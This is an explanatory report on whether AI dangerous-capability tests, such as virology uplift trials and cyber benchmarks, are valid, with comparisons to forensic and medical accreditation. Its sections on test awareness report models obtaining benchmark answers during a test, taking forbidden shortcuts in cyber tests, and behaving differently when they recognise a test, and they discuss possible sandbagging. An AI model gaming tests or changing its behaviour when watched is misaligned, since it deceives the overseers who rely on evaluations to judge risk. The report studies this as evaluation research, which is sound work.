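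Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two newer models, Reflection's Beam and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. On the 107 questions in the current Virology Capabilities Test that don't need images, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, while experts scored 21.1%. Reflection then gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, ten with each model. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

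Reflection had no internet-only group, so its trial doesn't measure uplift over a search engine. It does give a rough upper limit on uplift, because people can't gain more from a model than they achieve with it. Seventeen of the 20 participants wrote plans that earned nothing, despite having a model that scored more than twice as high as the experts. Refusals could explain some of these failures. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Scores and uplift can also differ because a model may correctly answer a harmless virology question but refuse to help with a weapon.

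### Why a trial is an imperfect reference

Unlike a chemist's reference material, an uplift trial has no certified value or small stated uncertainty, and some of its problems would remain even if it had thousands of participants.

Uplift trials always use a stand-in for the real task. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so they didn't have to acquire any, and it split the work into separate tasks that they didn't have to combine. Ho and Berg point out that such simplifications can overstate uplift, because the model might not help with the parts the trial left out. Trials can also understate uplift, since a real attempt could last much longer than eight weeks. Planning trials are further from the real task, because graders have to judge whether a plan would work without seeing it tried. Even a large uplift in the laboratory might not mean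 an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of Active Site's trial in which AI made people five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans.

Trial participants are also stand-ins for the people who might cause harm. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, about half of them from biological sciences, and were paid by the hour. Someone determined to cause harm might be more persistent and better at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone answered 49.2% of one set of molecular biology questions correctly, while novices using AI answered 25.3%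 correctly. A trial therefore measures a model and its users together. If people learn to use AI more skilfully, uplift could rise without any change in test scores.

Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group has. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the main scientific paper they needed. The group without AI averaged 58.2% and the group with AI 53.4%, whereas the AI group had done better on the other tests. Zhang and colleagues think the paper was the likely reason, although they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help. Active Site compared its AI group with people using an internet from which it had removed AI, unlike the internet most people now use. A company that compares its new model with a rival's will usually find less uplift than one that compares it with a search engine. A reference value for uplift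 therefore means little without a description of the comparison.

### How many people a trial needs

Laboratory work is hard for beginners, so few people in either group succeed and it takes a very large trial to detect a difference. Suppose that 5% of people would complete a project with the internet alone and 10% would complete it with AI. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

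n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation is:

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² = 431

The trial would need about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, together they would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial with groups the size of Active Site's would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the same doubling.

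Active Site had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the rates, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. Their errors suggest that expert judgement is not yet a good substitute for running the trial.

How precise Active Site's result is depends on whether the regulator defines uplift as a ratio or a difference. The ratio is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7. A regulator who had defined meaningful help as a rise of at least 10 points in the rate of completing the whole sequence could conclude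 that these models didn't provide it. The result for growing cells wouldn't support the same conclusion, because its interval runs from about −2 to +29 points. For a weapon that many people might try to make, the ratio could matter more than the difference, because doubling even a small success rate would double the expected number of successes.

### What evaluators can learn without a trial

Because trials are so expensive, researchers have also looked for evidence of validity in the test scores themselves. Kearns's structured capabilities model takes many AI models' scores on many tests and estimates a smaller set of capabilities that could have produced them. Psychologists do this for people by finding groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together, but with AI models this method mostly measures model size. Computer scientists instead predict scores on new tests from a summary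 of existing scores, but their method treats every score as exact, so it counts some of the noise as capability.

Kearns combines the two in a model with two layers, which in simplified form are:

capability = effect of the AI model's size + differences that size doesn't explain

test score = effect of the capabilities + measurement error

Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor that had represented size disappeared. The new model described the data more simply than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on new tests better than the computer scientists' method.

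An evaluator could use this approach to look for discriminant evidence by checking whether, after controlling for model size, the virology score still correlates with other virology tests, and much less with law examinations. A test that failed this check would be a poor candidate for an expensive trial. Passing would show only that the test measures something distinct, because neither equation includes uplift.

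Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examine a measure that is already tied to something outside the test. METR recorded or estimated how long skilled people take to complete each of 228 software tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. For GPT-4 it was about 4 minutes. The usual calculation assumes that:

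log odds of success = ability of the AI − β × log(human time)

The constant β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation implies that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the logarithm with a flexible curve and fitting it to results for 26 AIs. The curve predicted held-out results better than the logarithm did. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, it was nearly straight for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

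Two diagnostic plots have been proposed for anyone who reports time horizons. The first shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AIs. The points mostly follow a curve; if they were scattered at random, human time would be a meaningless scale for AI capability. The second shows each AI's chance of success at every task length, so readers can check whether a jump in the reported time horizon reflects a real change in performance.

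Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could borrow the first plot. For each stage of a harmless laboratory project, they could compare how often unaided novices fail with how often models give correct advice. If models were strong mainly at stages where novices already succeed, they would provide little uplift despite high scores. A single trial would show where novices fail, and evaluators could reuse the results for many models. But testing whether novices would understand and follow the advice would take a trial of each model.

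### Evidence across models

No one appears to have shown that any dangerous capability test predicts uplift across models. Of the trials described here, only Anthropic's and Reflection's give separate results for named models. Anthropic's covered three models, and Reflection's covered two that had nearly the same score. Good evidence would require many more models. If the true correlation between scores and uplift were 0.6, researchers would need about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting any correlation, even with perfect measurements of uplift. They would need about 33 models, each with its own trial of about 150 people, if the measurements were as noisy as Active Site's for growing cells and uplift had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models.

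Public data are scarce even for AI measurements that don't involve human participants. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public data on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the audit, four came from field experiments. Costa also examined linking scores on an old version of a test to scores on a new one. With six or seven systems tested on both versions, researchers could reliably detect an error in the slope of the line relating them only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% error would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. Relating test scores to uplift is harder, because each data point requires a trial.

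Costa recommends choosing shared systems that cover the whole range of scores. The same advice would make uplift trials more informative. Active Site gave one group all the best models. A future trial could instead give each group a single model, include some old, low-scoring models, and choose an outcome that about half of people achieve unaided, such as growing cells. This couldn't establish a precise relation between scores and uplift, but it could show whether people do noticeably better with the highest-scoring model than with the lowest. Until someone runs such a trial, a laboratory can report a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test but has no sound basis for converting it into an amount of uplift.

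## Does a validation done on one model hold for the next?

Even if a laboratory ran enough trials to link its virology score to uplift, those trials would have used earlier models, and the regulator has to judge a new one. Critics of accredited validation doubt that the link would hold for the new model. Defenders reply that a competent laboratory would know when to recheck the link.

### What counts as a new sample

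In chemistry, the matrix is everything in a sample except the substance being measured, so water and serum are different matrices for the nitrogen method. For an AI model, the matrix would include its training data, its training methods and the tools it can use. Chemists know a lot about how serum differs from water, but nobody has a comparable list of the important differences between AI models.

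A validation done on one version of a model may not hold for another version with the same name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

Psychologists have a more exact condition, called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that a test must measure the same thing in two groups before anyone can validly compare their scores. In its simplest form, the relation is:

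score = intercept + slope × capability + random error

Strong invariance requires the same intercept and slope in both groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies this requirement to comparisons between model architectures, but treats differences between versions of one model as a matter of stability. That seems too lenient if the developer changed the training data between versions, because the change could move the intercept.

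A regulator who applies an old cutoff of 50% to a new model assumes that the intercept and slope haven't changed. Repeating the test reduces only the random error, so a laboratory can measure a model's score very precisely even when the cutoff is wrong for that model. The cutoff can become wrong for a new model in at least four ways.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but they mostly search for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found such items for 76% of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

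The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the half it had not seen in any form. When reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, a rate the researchers consider realistic, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 or 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve. A similar effect could lift a model from 42% to 52% on the virology questions, past the cutoff, without making it any more useful to novices.

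Of the ordinary checks, comparison with another validated method, which ISO/IEC 17025 lists, is the most likely to reveal this. Repeating the test or re-marking the answers wouldn't reveal it, and keeping some questions secret wouldn't help much, since the gain extends to unseen questions of the same kind. But the comparison needs a second test on which the model could improve. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the comparison test for reasoning, where guessing would give about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show a gain.

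Models can also get answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search test and obtained its answers. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study took shortcuts in 8% to 14% of cybersecurity test runs, and that some of these shortcuts were explicitly forbidden. A laboratory would catch many such cases by reading the records of each run.

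### Scores near the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. It found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation means that the slope in the equation has fallen almost to zero. It is the easiest of the four failures to notice, because chemists routinely check whether a result lies within a method's working range.

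If a sample is too concentrated to measure, a chemist can dilute it tenfold and multiply the result by ten. Similarly, when AISI estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Even with this limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

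The effect of a token limit varies between models, unlike that of dilution, which has a fixed conversion factor. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased one model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours (sixfold), and the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14 (sevenfold). AISI finds that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. A laboratory therefore can't use a factor from an old model to work out what a new one could do without the limit.

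### Capability that the test fails to bring out

If the evaluator doesn't know that a token limit is holding the model back, the low score looks like a lack of capability. About 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that fixed limits can understate capability by more as models advance. A limit that was more than enough for every model in the validation study could therefore be too low for the next one, and the regulator would release a model she should have restricted.

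A ruggedness test would detect this only if the laboratory varied the conditions much more than chemists usually do. Raising the limit by 10% would probably change little, but raising it twentyfold would show whether the score was still climbing. AISI is trying to establish minimum limits in this way. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, so a virology question set may be less vulnerable than a task in which the model can check its work and try again. Even if the score has stopped climbing, somebody may later find better tools or instructions that raise it, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows.

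### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. The direction of the effect isn't obvious. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

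The effect can also change quickly between models. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small, tentative experiment, telling two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable that they were in a test. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut barely changed for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%, but fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. A laboratory that had checked only Fable 5.1 and assumed the result held for Fable 5.2 would have badly underestimated the effect. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

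These studies are about conduct, and none shows a model concealing a dangerous skill. If a model did hold back in a capability test, its score would be too low, and it might be equally low every time. A laboratory could look for other signs that the model recognised the test, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that only one of 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated across 37 models, so a reassuring result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. Developers also do not always report what evaluators need. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

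Ordinary validation checks were not designed for a sample that reacts to being measured. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use comes closest to addressing this, but it would be hard to repeat for weapons because evaluators have few genuine requests to compare with.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in its apps in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. To limit misuse, it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model receives a hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

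The removal also changed the matrix, so the lower score doesn't establish that the potential for misuse fell. The model may know less about hacking, or it may just have had less practice at tasks that resemble the test. The second possibility is the reverse of contamination, because it lowers the intercept while leaving capability much the same.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores from the same test: 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a DeepSeek model. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. If the versions differed only on those two tasks and the removal had no real effect, the full-data version would still do better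 on both one time in four. A larger test would show whether the fall was real.

Even a real fall might not hinder an attacker much. Suppose every task is equally hard and each attempt is independent. An 81% chance of success within three attempts means a 42.5% chance on each:

1 − (1 − 0.425)³ = 0.81

The released version would solve 89% of the tasks with four attempts and 94% with five, more than the full-data version solved with three. In practice, the released version may be unable to solve some tasks, however many attempts it gets. Moonshot could test this by allowing more attempts.

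Evaluators could also give the released and full-data versions of K3.1 Pro a different kind of test, such as "The Last Ones". NIST has published results for Kimi K3 on that test, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. If the released version of K3.1 Pro also did worse than the full-data version on it, the lower score on Moonshot's test would be less likely to reflect that test's format. Attackers can train a model further once its weights are public, so evaluators should repeat the comparison after giving each version the extra training and tools that a determined attacker might use. If the released version quickly caught up, removing the data would have achieved little.

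The most direct evidence would come from an uplift trial on a harmless network, with one group using the released version, one using the full-data version and one using the best tools already available. The third group matters because attackers can use DeepSeek's model instead. If people did as well with that model as with either version of K3.1 Pro, neither removing the data nor releasing the model would have made much difference to what attackers could do.

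### Revalidation triggers and control models

Defenders of validation can reply that these problems are no reason to abandon it, since a laboratory can state in advance what would make it revalidate its method. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, suggests events that could prompt new tests of a model. They include the model exceeding the previous best on general benchmarks, a developer adding tools or training it for a particular field, and outsiders discovering new ways to bring out its capabilities. A laboratory could revalidate its method after the same events, and add other triggers, such as a change in the training data on the test's subject or scores that are still rising at the token limit.

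Nearly every leading model would trigger revalidation under these conditions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training, would meet several of them. A new model appears about every two months and trials last eight weeks, so laboratories need a quicker check between full revalidations.

Chemists include a control sample of known content in each batch and stop if its result drifts. An open-weight model that has already been through an uplift trial could serve as a control, because its weights never change. If its virology score rose from 40% to 50%, something in the laboratory's procedure must have changed. For example, the marking might have become more lenient, or the answers might have appeared on a website the model can search.

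But a stable control doesn't show whether the new model was trained on similar questions, needs a higher token limit or recognises the test. To check these, the laboratory needs controls made from the new model itself, such as Moonshot's two versions. A developer could also train a version on reworded test questions to see whether the laboratory's second test detects this training. Making these controls requires the developer's help, and they don't measure uplift. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that is "sufficiently similar" to the one a company will release, but calls the definition of similarity an open scientific question. Laboratories would have to answer the same question before relying on an old validation.

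### When the next model is better than every earlier one

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how well models from one half-year, whose capabilities were known, could serve as references for predicting the capabilities of models from the next. The test used only questions that the three best older models had all answered correctly, and only the newer models' correct answers, so accuracy could not distinguish the models. The best method had an AI judge compare how pairs of models had reached their answers. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as capable as the average older one. The error did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best older model.

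That is good evidence for the defenders' reply, but the method failed in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For five of them, the average squared error in mathematics was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The judge underestimated the reasoning models' capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, while its typical error elsewhere was about half a unit. Extrapolation worked only for models that had improved in much the same way as earlier ones.

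The usual statistics would give little warning. Suppose a laboratory has run uplift trials on 14 models, with an average test score of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and fits a straight line to the results. The standard error of a prediction for a new model is:

s × √(1 + 1/14 + (score − 50)² / (13 × 15²))

Here s is the typical distance of the 14 results from the line. The standard error is 1.04s for a new model that scores 50% and 1.33s for one that scores 95%, an increase of only 28%. The formula accounts for uncertainty about where the line runs, but assumes that the same line continues.

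A regulator who only wants to flag models above 50% may not need to extrapolate, because a model that scores 95% gets flagged anyway. She does need to extrapolate if she sets a second, higher threshold for a degree of help that no earlier model has given. The laboratory then has no positive control (a model known to give that much help), so it can't estimate how often its test would miss such a model. Roughly the same is true of the whole sequence of virology tasks, because the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from the leading models of 2025.

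A human expert could answer novices' questions in place of the missing model, which would show whether the trial can detect as much help as an expert gives. It wouldn't show what test score to expect from a model that helps that much. The experts' score on the Virology Capabilities Test would be a poor cutoff, because the 2025 models that helped so little in the laboratory had already scored higher.

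## Has accreditation caught invalid methods in forensic science and medicine?

AI evaluators have very little history of accreditation, but crime and medical laboratories have decades of it. Both kinds of laboratory have used methods that turned out not to show what people thought they showed. If accreditation can expose a test that measures the wrong thing, assessors should have noticed that some of these methods were invalid.

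### Foundational validity and validity as applied

The best-known investigation is *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists who advised the US president. The report examined methods of judging whether a sample from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a bullet, came from a particular person or gun.

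PCAST separated two questions that courts had often treated as one. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a given case can use it reliably and did so. An examiner can follow an unsound method perfectly, or get a wrong answer from a sound one because someone swapped two samples. For the virology test, foundational validity would depend on whether scores are a good guide to uplift, and validity as applied on whether this laboratory ran and marked the test properly.

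Many forensic methods rely on an examiner's judgement, so nobody can check them step by step. PCAST wanted researchers to test these methods with black-box studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes. The samples should resemble those in real cases, the researchers should fix the design in advance, and the people running the study should have no stake in the result. More than one group should also reach similar conclusions.

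Examiners can't measure error rates from casework, because nobody knows the right answers. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, on the grounds that the unit had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. This assumed that the unit knew of every mistake it had made. Similarly, an AI laboratory that has never received a complaint about its virology test can't conclude that the test is rarely wrong.

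### Error rates for four kinds of evidence

The table shows how often examiners in the main studies declared a match between samples from different sources. The figures in brackets are PCAST's upper 95% confidence bounds, which it wanted juries to hear.

| Evidence | Main studies | False matches | Foundationally valid in 2016? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitemarks | A few small studies, none with a suitable design | About 1 in 6 in two of them | No |
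| Firearms | One black-box study with 218 examiners | 1 in 66 (1 in 46) | Not yet, because nobody had repeated the study |
| Fingerprints | An FBI study with 169 examiners | 1 in 604 (1 in 306) | Yes |
| Fingerprints | A study by Miami-Dade police | 1 in 24 (1 in 18) | Yes |
| DNA from one or two people | Checks of each laboratory step | Coincidental matches are extremely rare, and human error is much more common | Yes |
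| DNA from three or more people, analysed by software | Tests on known mixtures, mostly by the software's developers | No single rate | Only for some programs and some three-person mixtures |

Bitemark analysis did worst. In one study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and answered three basic questions about each, including whether it was a human bitemark. At least 90% of them agreed on all three questions for only eight injuries. PCAST thought the method's prospects were so poor that it advised against spending much money on improving it.

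Most of the studies that seemed to show near-perfect accuracy among firearms examiners had a serious flaw. In a closed-set study, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the options, so an examiner can succeed by choosing the closest match. In real cases, the right gun may not be there. Examiners in the closed-set studies made 2 false matches in more than 10,000 conclusive answers, while the rate in the black-box study was nearly 80 times as high. A multiple-choice test can overstate an AI model's ability in the same way, since a novice whose experiment has failed has no list of options that is sure to include the cause.

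The error rate also depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In the firearms study, examiners called 735 of 2,178 comparisons between different guns inconclusive. PCAST left these out because juries mostly hear conclusive results. Including them would lower the error rate from 1 in 66 to 1 in 99. People who evaluate AI models have to make a similar choice about questions a model refuses to answer.

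Even a well-measured average error rate may not describe most examiners. Five of the 218 firearms examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner judged ten pairs from different guns, so these five wrongly matched about 40% of their pairs, while the others wrongly matched about one in a thousand. A court therefore needs to know about the individual examiner as well as the method. Accreditation could help by requiring regular proficiency tests, in which examiners work on samples with known answers. But the president of the leading US company that supplies these tests has said publicly that forensic laboratories prefer easy ones.

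### Were the laboratories accredited?

In 2014, 88% of the 409 public crime laboratories in the US were accredited, up from 70% in 2002, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2016). Among the 193 state laboratories, 99% were accredited and 58% examined firearms. Since only about two state laboratories lacked accreditation, roughly 110 accredited ones must have been examining firearms two years before PCAST found the foundations of that work inadequate. The census doesn't show whether each laboratory's scope of accreditation included firearms, but it would be surprising if most had left out such a common service.

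Bitemark analysis is different because laboratory accreditation never covered it. It is not among the laboratory functions in the census, and the examiners in the studies were mostly dentists, certified individually by their professional board. The board certified them to analyse bitemarks even though they could not agree on what a bitemark was.

The clearest failure involved DNA analysis in Texas, which has required its crime laboratories to be accredited since 2005. In 2015, several Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate the statistics in old cases, expecting small corrections. In one case, the probability of a coincidental match rose from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The laboratories had changed how they applied a formula for mixtures of several people's DNA, and existing guidelines had never properly specified how to use it. The state's public safety department listed more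 than 24,000 mixture cases from 1999 to 2015 that might need review. According to PCAST, prosecutors, a state commission and outside scientists uncovered the extent of the problem. Its account does not mention accreditation assessors playing a part.

The report also cites an analysis which estimated that at least 50 major laboratories reported fraud, failed proficiency tests or similar problems between 2005 and 2011, and that 28 of them were accredited. About 80% of all laboratories were accredited by then, so if accreditation made no difference, about 40 of the 50 should have been accredited. Accredited laboratories may therefore have behaved somewhat better than others, although they may also have differed in size or in how readily they reported problems. These figures concern conduct and provide little evidence about whether the laboratories' methods were valid.

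PCAST concluded that accreditation cannot substitute for evidence that a method works, and noted that pseudoscientific disciplines also have accreditation programmes and codes of ethics. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) added that good professional practices alone "can never establish the validity or degree of reliability of any particular method", which only testing the method can do.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to test their methods, as defenders of fit-for-purpose validation can point out, but the requirement did not ensure that crime laboratories did so. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 83% of crime laboratories were accredited to an international standard in 2014, yet the first suitable study of firearms examiners appeared only that year, and the Defense Department funded it.

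The firearms examiners' criterion suggests how this could happen. Their professional association let an examiner declare a common origin when two sets of marks were in "sufficient agreement". It defined agreement as sufficient when the examiner considered it practically impossible that another tool had made the marks. PCAST pointed out that this definition is circular. A laboratory could still write the criterion into its procedures, train people to use it and keep excellent records, and an assessor could confirm all this without learning how often the examiners were wrong.

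This history shows that accredited laboratories can use inadequately tested methods for years in work that sends people to prison. It can't show how many bad methods accreditation has stopped, because a laboratory that drops a method it can't validate causes no scandal, and nobody seems to have counted such cases.

### Replies from prosecutors and forensic scientists

American prosecutors' national association, NDAA (2016), complained, among other things, that PCAST wanted independent researchers to carry out validation studies when several of its own members were far from independent. The complaint matters somewhat where PCAST's report relies on judgement, such as its view that one good firearms study was not enough, but much less for the error counts, which come from published studies that anyone can check.

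On the day PCAST released its report, the Justice Department said the report had overlooked numerous studies that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. PCAST asked for those studies and received responses from 26 parties, who cited more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. The department eventually replied that it had no further studies to offer. Nobody produced another suitable black-box study of firearms analysis or any study that validated bitemark analysis.

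Some organisations argued that experience, research on how features vary, or professional standards could establish validity without a direct test. PCAST answered that none had explained how. A committee of fingerprint experts argued more persuasively that black-box studies, though necessary, might use up scarce research money that the field also needed for replacing judgement with objective measurements. PCAST largely agreed about fingerprints, because suitable studies already existed.

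The strongest reply was that a laboratory's error rate should be lower than a single examiner's. In the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, 35 of the 42 false matches looked like clerical errors, and the Justice Department argued that a second examiner would catch most mistakes before they reached court. PCAST thought this plausible but wanted evidence, since two examiners might make the same mistake on a difficult print. It also refused to remove the apparent clerical errors after the fact, which would have lowered the study's false-match rate from 1 in 24 to 1 in 137.

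### What changed by 2026

Several more black-box studies have now tested firearms examiners. In one, run by NIST with the research organisation Noblis, 49 examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons. Two of them made more than half of the false matches, and three made nearly half of the false exclusions. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) considers what laboratories should do about these results. Most of the group's members are firearms examiners, but their conclusions are not especially favourable to the profession.

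The study gave some support to the Justice Department's argument about second examiners. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught these errors. But only 12% of participants said their agencies always required this kind of blind check. The Bullet Black Box Working Group recommends having a second examiner verify every comparison.

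It also warns strongly against quoting one overall error rate. Results depended on the model of gun, the ammunition and how badly the bullets were damaged, and almost all the false exclusions involved two different types of bullet fired from the same gun. An overall rate would depend on the mix of guns and bullets the researchers chose. A miss rate for the virology test would similarly depend on which AI models the laboratory included, which is a reason to distrust a single figure even after a large validation study.

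PCAST had also recommended that NIST evaluate the foundations of forensic methods. NIST's scientific foundation reviews resemble the separate method review that some people propose for AI. The reviewers gather the published evidence for a method, and any data that laboratories will share, and judge whether that evidence supports examiners' claims, without accrediting anyone.

Three of the reviews show how differently this can turn out:

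- NIST's *Bitemark Analysis* (2022) found that the data do not support the field's main premises, including that each person's front teeth make a unique pattern and that skin records the pattern accurately. NIST finalised the review in 2023. A later NIST form on research needs still lists studies of the field's validity as necessary, and its author knew of none under way.
- A 2021 draft of the review of DNA mixtures found too little public data for anyone to assess the methods' reliability independently, according to NIST. Laboratories had carried out validation studies, but outsiders often could not see enough of the results. The final version, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, appeared three and a half years after the draft.
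- The review of firearms had still not reached the draft stage in late November 2026, according to the web page for NIST's *Firearm Examination*, although its authors were giving talks about it by 2022.

The DNA review shows why access to validation files matters for AI laboratories. If only the laboratory and its assessor can read the file, a regulator cannot check whether the evidence suits her decision. The firearms review shows that a separate reviewer, even one who is independent and well qualified, may take longer to finish a review than an AI model stays in use.

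Reviewers also can't make anyone act on their findings. PCAST left the admissibility of evidence to judges. The early history of DNA evidence suggests that the people who rely on results have more influence. Such evidence entered American courts in the late 1980s, before laboratories had validated procedures for declaring a match. After a New York court rejected some of it in 1989, scientists worked together to develop reliable methods, and analysis of DNA from a single person later became the standard for judging other forensic evidence. A regulator that rejected unvalidated virology scores might have a similar effect.

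### Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

Some forensic scientists compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients without firm evidence. PCAST replied that doctors have the patient's consent and that courts require expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. But doctors have a clearer vocabulary for tests than forensic scientists do, because they distinguish a test's analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility.

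A blood test for CA-125, a protein that many ovarian cancers release, can be evaluated in three ways. Its analytical validity is whether the laboratory measures the amount of CA-125 correctly. Its clinical validity is how well the result identifies women who have, or will develop, ovarian cancer. Its clinical utility is whether women are better off for having had the test.

A laboratory could measure CA-125 equally well in two groups of women, yet the results could be much more useful in one group than in the other. Suppose a high reading occurs in 80% of women with ovarian cancer and 2% of women without it. Among 100,000 older women with no symptoms, perhaps 40 have the disease. The test would flag 32 of them and about 2,000 healthy women, so fewer than 2% of the flagged women would have cancer. Among 1,000 women at a specialist clinic where one in five has cancer, the same test would flag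 160 women with cancer and 16 without it, so 91% of the flagged women would have cancer. Clinical validity therefore depends on who takes the test, as Messick argued for test scores in education.

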